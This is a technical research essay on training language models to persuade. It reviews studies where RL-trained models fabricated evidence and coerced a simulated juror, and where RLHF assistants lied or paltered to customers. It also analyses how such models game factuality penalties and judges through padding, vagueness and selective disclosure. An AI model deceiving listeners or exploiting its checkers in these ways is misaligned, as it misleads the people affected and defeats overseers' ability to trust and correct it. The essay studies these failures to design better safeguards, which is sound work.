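The format score is for laying out the response correctly. Nothing in the reward depends on the truth, although the prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents.

A judge model then checked each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which the researchers class as misaligned. Four are distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, belief coercion (dictating what the juror should conclude) and procedural manipulation (misstating the rules, such as the burden of proof). The researchers define "aligned" fairly loosely, since the 31 aligned strategies include time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt.

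### Training on belief shift alone

Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest possible shift from a starting belief of 0.1 is 0.90, so both models brought the juror close to certainty.

The number of distinct misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion grew most. By the end, 73% of conversations with the neutral juror and nearly all of those with the stubborn juror contained a fabrication.

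In one trial from before 1914, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in evidence. It also wrote that only one of the men could enter the room where the bag was hidden, though a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. It then wrote to the juror that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%.

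The juror's instructions help to explain why fabrication worked so well. The juror is told that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it reveals "is always true". The stubborn juror is also told to discount vague arguments and demand specific, decisive and corroborated proof. The persuader therefore has an obvious incentive to invent specific proof, because the listener wants it and will believe it.

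A rough calculation shows how far this simulated juror may differ from people. If the extra fabrications caused the 4B model's entire increase in belief shift, each added about 0.07 (0.37 divided by 5). In the experiments on political issues, each additional claim, true or false, added 0.0017 to 0.003 on the same scale. The 0.07 is probably too high, because the model also became more coercive and may have learned to argue better. Some gap is also expected, because a written confession should count for more in a trial than one more statistic does in a policy debate. But a gap of more than 20 times suggests that training against this juror exaggerates the reward for fabrication.

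Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations by models under several prompts to see which strategies the juror responded to. They controlled for the difficulty of each trial and for the combination of model and prompt, then correlated the presence of each strategy with the juror's final belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, though several aligned strategies, including logical appeals, also correlated positively. A model can therefore earn reward without misaligned persuasion, but the reward does nothing to discourage such persuasion.

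Training also substantially increased fabrications on two tasks that neither model had trained on, and more than doubled them for the 8B model. In House Showing, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in Nutrition Advice, a nutritionist advises a patient. Both tasks come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

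### Deception and hallucination

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the persuading model recognises that the claim has no support, and hallucination if it does not.

To tell them apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each persuader at each of three points in training (steps 0, 50 and 100). They then asked the model whether each claim was true, again at each of the three points. One version of the question gave the model only the case and the evidence list. The other returned the model to the point in the conversation just before it had made the claim, and had the judge demand a truthful answer.

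There were three patterns:

- Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise.
- For the same set of fabrications, models from later in training accepted more of them as true.
- Models accepted more fabrications when they answered as the prosecutor than when they answered outside the conversation.

Some of the fabrication is therefore hallucination, and persuasion training seems to make models worse at recognising it. But every claim in these tests was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would also score worse, even if it could still tell true claims from false ones.

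A factuality floor treats deception and hallucination alike, because the checker assesses only the claim. In training, a model can deceive less by dropping claims it recognises as false, but to hallucinate less it has to learn to check its claims against the evidence or make fewer of them.

### Instructions and clean demonstrations

The researchers first tried to prevent misaligned strategies without changing the reward. One method was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Another added supervised fine-tuning on 614 demonstration conversations in which the judge had found no misaligned strategy. These came either from the persuader itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The table shows the change in misaligned strategies per trial before any reinforcement learning.

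| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with definitions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own clean demonstrations | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | −45.1% | −16.4% |

These gains faded once the models trained on belief shift alone, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others. Sometimes a model correctly listed the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its message to the juror.

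### The fixed penalty

The next runs added the fixed penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy. Three kinds in one conversation bring a penalty of 0.9, which cancels the largest possible belief shift. The results against the stubborn juror after 200 steps are below, with percentages presumably relative to the models before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
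|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Without a penalty, belief shift rose by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, though those runs used a simpler prompt and half as many steps. The penalty evidently removed much of the gain in persuasion. Fabricated evidence had produced part of the original gain, so a developer who wants honest persuasion would not count all of the reduction as a loss.

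Clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini improved both measures at the same penalty. The persuader's own demonstrations gave little lasting benefit, even though the 8B model started out cleaner with them than with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations. GPT-5.4-mini's examples probably helped by showing how to persuade well without misaligned strategies, which is hard for a small model to discover by trial and error. With these examples and the penalty, both persuaders reached tradeoffs between the two measures comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same test. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern.

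### Why distortion fell less than coercion

Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies. Wei and colleagues describe distortive ones as harder to reduce but don't establish why.

A likely cause is that the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a conversation, not how often. A conversation loses 0.3 whether it contains one fabrication or six. A persuader that has already invented a witness can therefore invent a document and a date without further penalty, and one that cuts its fabrications from six to two still receives the same penalty.

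GRPO makes this worse because it trains the model only on differences in reward between conversations about the same trial. Suppose the number of fabrications per conversation follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Then 63% of conversations contain at least one fabrication if the average is one, and 99.8% do if the average is six. The chance that all eight conversations in a group contain a fabrication is about 3% at an average of one and 98% at an average of six. When all eight do, the penalty for false information lowers every reward by the same 0.3, so the differences between them don't change. The model then gets no signal to fabricate less, however large the penalty is.

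Hallucination probably contributes too. A model can stop telling the juror what to believe just by changing its phrasing, but it can't selectively remove fabrications it doesn't recognise. Penalty training did not significantly improve the models' ability to recognise them.

### Teaching the model to recognise fabrications

If hallucination caused most of the problem, better recognition should reduce it. The researchers tested this by adding a second training task, in which the persuader had to label claims as true or false from within the conversation. The training set had 481 claims of each of four kinds:

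- fabrications taken from the persuader's own conversations
- real items of evidence
- real items with one detail changed
- real items in different words

The last two kinds kept the model from relying on length or style, because its own fabrications averaged about 10 words and real items about 33.

The models learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained for 100 steps on belief shift alone. The extra task taught them to label a claim correctly when asked, while the persuasion reward still encouraged false claims. By the researchers' definitions, a model that recognises nearly all its fabrications and still makes them has moved from hallucination towards deception.

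Recognition may still help alongside a penalty, because a model that can identify its false claims could drop them and keep the rest. Wei and colleagues report no run that combines the two.

### One model as listener and judge

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the judge that identified the persuader's strategies. Phrasing that this model is unusually likely to accept could therefore raise the juror's belief and also escape the penalty. This risk is reduced because the judge has the evidence list when it checks for fabrication, while the juror never does. Replacing the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at test time gave similar tradeoffs, but this didn't test whether the persuader depends on one particular judge.

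The judge's rules also leave gaps. The judge counts a claim as false information only if it invents a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document or a date. It doesn't count unjustified conclusions, statements that something is absent (such as "no witness saw") or doubtful cases. These rules avoid false alarms, but a persuader under a penalty could replace invented documents with unsupported statements about what nobody saw. The judge also may not apply the rules consistently. The paper's example of a fabricated claim is that no one reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, which the rules seem to exclude.

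Computer science PhD students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 out of 1. This is reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to the judge's verdicts instead of labelling the conversations from scratch. The conversations also came only from untrained models and from penalised models at step 100. None came from the unpenalised models that fabricated most, or from the end of penalty training, when the persuader had had the most time to adapt to the judge.

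### Other persuasion training

Other studies confirm that reinforcement learning makes small models more persuasive to simulated listeners, but they do not measure how accuracy changes. Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B with PPO and GRPO on about 2,700 claims from debates and other sources. The listener, Llama 3.1 8B, gave its stance on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average gain in stance over three rounds, including tests on two listeners not used in training.

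| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The trained persuader scored higher with all three listeners, so it had not just learned the weaknesses of one. But the choice of listener affected the score much more than training did. Replacing Llama with Mistral raised the untrained persuader's score by 1.13 points, while training raised it by at most 0.33. A developer who sets a ceiling on persuasion, or uses a persuasion score to estimate the effect on people, would reach very different conclusions depending on the listener.

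Liu and colleagues got larger gains by rewarding belief changes at each turn as well as the final outcome. Their best 4-billion-parameter persuader, trained with a fixed weight of 0.5 on the turn-by-turn reward, won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that had only a prompt, did so in 25.8%. Success depended heavily on the weight. The best model won full agreement in 35.8% of scenarios without the turn-by-turn reward and in 30.0% at a weight of 1. The researchers warn that developers can't choose this weight from the training reward. They also tracked how often the persuader cited figures or precedents, but not whether these were true.

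Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to deceive less, which is closer to the aim of a factuality floor. They measured belief misalignment, which is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. For the house seller, the truth is five features of the house, such as whether it has a garage. Across four tasks, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

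The table shows their results for House Showing. KTO is an algorithm that learns from examples labelled good or bad.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
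| PPO for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the Instruct model, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter, although the researchers report no significant sacrifice in task performance. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, because the reward fell just as much in the KTO run that trained for task reward alone. Since that run failed to improve even its only objective, these experiments provide little evidence about how much persuasion a developer must give up for accuracy. The most encouraging result came from fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, which roughly halved belief misalignment compared with the Instruct model and left the task reward unchanged. Clean demonstrations also helped in the Old Bailey trials.

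All of these listeners are language models, which may be easier to persuade than people. Wei and colleagues cite another training study, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs* (Bozdag and colleagues, August 2026).

### What an adaptive floor would change

A factuality floor would replace the yes-or-no label for false information with the share of claims that the evidence list supports. Suppose a conversation in the Old Bailey task contains 20 factual claims. One fabrication gives an accuracy of 0.95 and six give 0.70, so a floor of 0.90 allows two. Each fabrication the model removes would then improve its score, and conversations about the same trial would usually differ in accuracy, giving GRPO differences to learn from. Most of this benefit comes from counting claims, so a fixed penalty on the share of unsupported claims would also provide it.

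The adaptive multiplier would also let developers control the final level of accuracy. Wei and colleagues never give a number for L₀, their required level of alignment, and they report results only for penalties of 0 and 0.3, so readers can't tell whether 0.3 was too strict or too lenient. With a multiplier holding average accuracy near 0.90, developers could compare clean demonstrations, prompts and training algorithms to see which leaves the model most persuasive. The weak KL penalty in these runs makes automatic adjustment more valuable, but it also calls for a small step size α.

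The multiplier would probably not improve the tradeoff itself, since the right fixed weight should in theory lead to the same policy. Clean demonstrations from a stronger model did improve the tradeoff, and a developer could combine them with a floor.

A factuality floor would also do little about coercion. Telling a juror to convict isn't a factual claim, and a checker that compares claims with the evidence list could easily miss a misstatement of the burden of proof. Belief coercion was among the strategies most strongly associated with the juror's final belief, so a persuader that can no longer invent evidence might use more of it. Preventing that would require a second constraint with its own multiplier.

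The simulated juror would also keep its unusual trust in whatever the prosecutor presents. This would raise λ, because the multiplier has to offset the reward the listener gives for fabrication. The resulting policy might then lose more persuasiveness than one trained against a listener who doubted some of the evidence.

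## How a model can meet the floor and still mislead

A factuality floor constrains only the average share of a message's checkable claims that a fact-checker accepts. Training can still change how many claims the model makes, how specific they are, which facts it leaves out and which kinds of falsehood it uses. The evidence on these changes comes mostly from models trained for factual accuracy or user satisfaction, so applying it to a persuasive model trained under a floor is an inference.

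### Padding with true claims

Suppose a message has 12 true claims and 8 false ones, so its accuracy is 0.60. If the model adds 20 true claims, accuracy rises to 0.80 (32 out of 40), but all 8 false claims remain. A model that keeps B false claims meets a floor F once it makes at least B × F / (1 − F) true ones. For 8 false claims, that is 32 true claims at a floor of 0.80, 72 at 0.90 and 152 at 0.95, so a high floor makes padding with true claims impractical in a short conversation.

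Persuasion training may encourage padding, because people tend to find messages with more claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use a lot of information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. At the accuracy rates given earlier (62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others), that is roughly 10 false claims per conversation instead of 2.

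*Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows padding in a training run. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GRPO to give long answers to factual questions, using the reward

S / (T + 1) + w₁ log(1 + S) + w₂ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

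| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

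Adding the detail term to precision raised the score by 4.8 points without reducing the number of unsupported claims. The model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term largely corrected this, but precision alone still doesn't measure how many unsupported claims a model makes. The models in the fourth and last rows differ by only about a point in precision, and a floor of 0.65 would accept both, yet the model in the last row made 57% more unsupported claims.

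### Shares, caps and weights

A developer could instead cap the average number of false claims, or weight each claim by its importance. The table compares these measures on invented messages, with minor claims weighted 0.1 and all others 1.

| Message | Share of true claims | False claims | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 true, 8 false | 0.60 | 8 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus 20 minor true claims | 0.80 | 8 | 0.64 |
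| The same, minus 5 false claims | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 1 true, 3 false | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 19 minor true claims, 1 important false one | 0.95 | 1 | 0.66 |

Padding a message with true claims doesn't help it meet a cap of three false claims, but a short message that is mostly false can still meet the cap. Adding a floor of 0.80 to the cap rules out both the padded message and the short one. The last message, whose only important claim is false, still passes both tests but fails a floor on the weighted share.

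The weights are hard to set. One option is to delete each claim in turn and measure how much the simulated listener's belief falls, which takes 20 extra runs of the listener for a message with 20 claims. A persuader could learn to defeat this measure by repeating a falsehood in several sentences, so deleting any one changes little. A cap with its own multiplier is simpler and would probably remove most of the benefit of padding.

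### Vagueness and loss of detail

A model can also raise its score by rewording false claims so that they are too vague to check. For example, "Crime fell by 40% in cities that tried this" might become "Many experts think this makes streets safer". If the model rewords 5 of the false claims in the message with 12 true and 8 false claims, and the fact-checker no longer counts those 5 as factual claims, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 12 / 15, or 0.80. The listener may still get much the same impression. Counting uncheckable claims as failures would help, but only if the claim-extraction software still detects them.

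Hackenburg and colleagues leave conversations with no factual claims out of their accuracy averages. This makes sense for measurement, but in training it would let a model meet the floor by making no checkable claims in the conversations where it would otherwise be least accurate.

Evidence that factuality rewards make answers less detailed is mixed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that optimising for factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed, but in its published comparison the precision reward raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. That reward is S / (T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The extra 1 may explain the difference, because it penalises very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine scores 0.9.

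The clearest loss of detail came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had the model write 10 answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter, to 17.5. When they used DPO, they paired only answers of similar length, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. The answers regained their detail but not their quality, winning only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's.

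*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a factual checklist, prepared in advance for each question, with rewards for general quality and a penalty on length. The length penalty discourages padding but also adds to the pressure to leave out information. In persuasion training, a checklist could offset that pressure if it included facts against the persuader's case and the model were rewarded for mentioning them.

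A model trained to persuade is probably less likely to use vagueness than padding. At the earlier estimates of 0.17 to 0.30 points per claim, replacing 5 checkable claims with vague statements would reduce persuasion by 0.9 to 1.5 points if the vague statements had no effect. Training only for accuracy would not penalize that loss.

### How true reports can persuade a rational judge

Even if every claim is true, specific and relevant, the persuader still chooses what to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much this choice can achieve against a fully rational listener. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she convicts.)

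The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run, and must report the result honestly. With no investigation the judge never convicts, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones:

- The test points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief rises to exactly 0.5 and she convicts.
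- In the other 40% of cases the test points to innocence. No guilty defendant gets this result, so her belief falls to 0 and she acquits.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. Each verdict is still the best one available given the evidence.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to her prior, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. When the test points to innocence, her belief in guilt falls from 0.3 to 0, but this doesn't hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted anyway. When it points to guilt, her belief rises to 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict, so stronger evidence would not help the prosecutor.

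By the same rule, a listener's average belief can't move if their prior is correct on average and they allow for how the persuader selects evidence. The prosecutor gains only because the verdict changes abruptly at 0.5. A persuader trained on belief shift can therefore earn a positive average shift only if the listener has a wrong prior or doesn't fully allow for selection. In the Old Bailey runs, the stubborn juror's average belief rose from 0.10 to 0.96, far more than a juror with an accurate prior could move after allowing for selection.

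Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal results. A language model usually can, because it sees the evidence before deciding what to mention. Suppose the prosecutor runs three independent tests of the same kind and reports one that points to guilt if there is one, while the judge believes there was only one test. An innocent defendant is acquitted only if all three tests point to innocence, which happens 19% of the time. The judge convicts in 87% of cases, and only 35% of the people she convicts are guilty, even though every result the prosecutor reports is true and would pass a fact-check.

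Cheng and You present selective disclosure as a way for language models to influence decisions without deception, and say that revealing part of the information often works better than revealing all or none. That description fits the prosecutor who runs one test better than the one who hides two tests, but an accuracy floor doesn't distinguish between them.

There is a similar gap in the Old Bailey trials, where Wei and colleagues count misrepresentation, which distorts real evidence, separately from fabrication. A checker that looks for each claim on the evidence list is well suited to catching fabrication, but it could easily pass a witness's words quoted without the sentence that qualified them. Misrepresentation also tended to go with a higher final belief, so a floor that only reduced fabrication would probably leave the model another effective way to mislead.

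### Measurements of misleading but true statements

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how RLHF affects paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. They tested shopping assistants built on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and trained for user satisfaction. The assistant could see some or all of the features of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and had to ask about the rest.

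In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter and asked which suitable model was cheapest. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two models with that filter and gave the lower price, $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It correctly described that model as corded and bagless, but didn't mention that the product information gave no filter type.

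RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The table shows how four kinds of misleading language changed. The last two columns give each kind's estimated effect on the quality of customers' decisions, where negative numbers mean worse decisions.

| Kind of language | Increase in frequency | Effect on decisions before RLHF | Effect on decisions after RLHF |
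|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Vague qualifiers | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 (not significant) |

After RLHF, paltering (misleading with selective truths) was more common and more harmful than before, and it did more damage than unverified claims. Vague qualifiers did no measurable harm at that stage, which suggests that paltering is a bigger concern than vagueness, at least in shopping. These effects come from a regression, so they may partly reflect the kinds of question that led to each kind of answer.

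Paltering increased much less on two other benchmarks, by 7.9% for a wide range of advisory roles and 4.1% for political topics. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering also increased paltering, by 11.5%. Telling it to serve a company's interests alongside the user's, which puts it in much the same position as a persuader, increased paltering by 9.7%.

These models had no factuality floor, and outright falsehoods increased too. When a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the Llama 3 assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. The study therefore shows that rewarding users' approval can increase both misleading truths and lies, but not that models turn to misleading truths when training penalises lies. They seem likely to do so under a floor, which would penalise only the lies. Costello and colleagues found that a model's most accurate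 conversations still raised belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that misleading truths would still persuade people.

Adding a second constraint, on paltering, would require a reliable way to detect it. Liang and colleagues used o3-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with the majority view of 10 people on each of 30 scenarios. For paltering, the judge matched the majority 70% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. The people hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge matched the majority every time when at least 80% of people agreed, so it may be dependable in obvious cases. But the people saw only the conversation, not the hidden product information, so they would have had trouble noticing omissions. Training against such a judge would probably remove obvious paltering and leave subtler forms.

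### How checker errors change the true accuracy

Everything so far assumes that the fact-checker is right about each claim. Suppose it accepts a share s of true claims and a share f of false ones. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy m is

m = s·p + f(1 − p)

so p = (m − f) / (s − f). The table gives the true accuracy behind a measured 0.80 when the checker accepts 95% of true claims.

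| False claims the checker accepts | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0 |

At 20%, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happen to cancel. At 80%, the model could meet the floor without making a single true claim.

Published validations don't always give the two error rates needed for this calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, report a correlation of 0.84 between their checker and professionals, but the correlation would be the same if the checker scored every message 10 points too high. They also chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. This tests the checker across the whole range, but the correlation would probably be lower on an ordinary sample, where most messages are fairly accurate.

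Liang and colleagues' judge agreed with the human majority on 90% of scenarios when checking for unverified claims. If a fact-checker were right about 90% of claims and measured accuracy at 0.80, true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.70 (if every error was accepting a false claim) to 0.90 (if every error was rejecting a true one).

The checker's error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training under the floor rewards false claims that the checker accepts. In the earlier three-message example with β at 0.2, suppose the checker gives 1 in 20 exaggerated messages an accuracy of 0.95 instead of their true 0.60. These undetected messages make up 1.7% of the reference model's output and 3.9% after training for persuasion alone. With a floor of 0.80, they rise to 15%, and true accuracy is 0.75 although measured accuracy is 0.80.

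The undetected messages are as persuasive as other exaggerated messages but score higher on accuracy, so their odds relative to those messages rise by a factor of e^(0.35λ/β), or about 9 when λ is 1.26. Raising λ or weakening the KL penalty increases this factor.

### Stronger checkers and fresh audits

A stronger checker would leave the model fewer errors to exploit, but running one during training takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. The faster version still ran on 32 high-end GPUs, compared with 40 for training the model and generating its answers.

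The paper evaluates the results with the original VeriScore, which uses different models from the training checker to extract and verify claims. The gains held up, which is partial evidence that the model hadn't just learned to exploit the training checker's weaknesses. However, both checkers follow the same procedure and could make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that training against one checker may bias the model towards that checker's quirks, and it has no human validation.

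Audits by people can measure the errors that remain. Suppose measured accuracy is 0.80, and fact-checkers review 400 claims that the checker accepted and 100 that it rejected. If 15% of the accepted claims are false and 10% of the rejected ones are true, true accuracy is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70

with a margin of error of about 0.03 if errors in different claims are independent. These results imply that the checker accepts 97% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a true accuracy of 0.80 would require a measured floor of about 0.86. Raising the floor also increases the reward for claims that the checker wrongly accepts, so the developer should audit the new model as well.

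The audited claims must come from the trained model, on prompts it hasn't seen, because an audit of the starting model would miss whatever the model learned to exploit during training. Human fact-checkers are more practical for audits than for checking every answer during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites an estimate of $4 per answer for human verification. At that rate, auditing 1,000 answers would cost $4,000, while checking every answer in a run like the paper's, with about 4,000 questions and four answers to each, would cost around $64,000 and slow training considerably.

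An audit of individual claims has the same gap as the automated checker, because it can't detect a false impression built from true statements.

### Constraints on the listener's final beliefs

A developer could also limit how inaccurate the listener's beliefs are after the conversation. This could catch padding, vagueness and selective truth together, because it measures the impression a message leaves. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to reduce one such measure, belief misalignment.

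The prosecutor example shows what such a limit would allow. Every report in the table is true. The error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability of guilt and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent).

| What the prosecutor does | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Error in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Runs and reports one test | 60% | 70% | 0.15 |
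| Runs three tests and reports only one | 87% | 43% | 0.22 |
| Reveals the truth | 30% | 100% | 0 |

A rule that the conversation mustn't increase the error in the judge's beliefs would allow the single test and reject the concealed ones. That seems right, since the single test makes her beliefs more accurate, although her verdicts are no better than with no investigation. But the concealed tests only narrowly break the rule, even though correct verdicts fall from 70% to 43%. Where beliefs lead to a decision, it would be better to constrain the quality of the decision directly.

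Either constraint requires the developer to know the truth. A developer can know the features of a house or a vacuum cleaner, but not whether a tax should rise. For policy questions, the developer could test the listener only on the facts behind the opinion, such as who pays the tax now. A persuader might then learn to leave the listener with accurate beliefs about the tested facts and false beliefs about others, so the test questions would need to vary.

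When the evidence is a fixed list, as in the Old Bailey trials, the developer could compare the listener's final belief with the belief the same listener forms after reading the whole list. The developer wouldn't need to know whether the defendant was guilty, and would have to compute the second belief only once per trial. Limiting the difference between the two beliefs would penalise omission and misrepresentation as well as fabrication. A strict limit would leave the persuader little to do except present the evidence fairly, so the developer would have to decide how much advocacy to allow.

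All of these constraints depend on how well the simulated listener represents people. If the listener is more trusting than people are, the limit will usually be stricter than necessary. A listener that notices omissions better than people do is more dangerous, because the model could satisfy the limit in training and still mislead its actual audience. Developers could check for this by asking people the same factual questions before and after they talk to the finished model.
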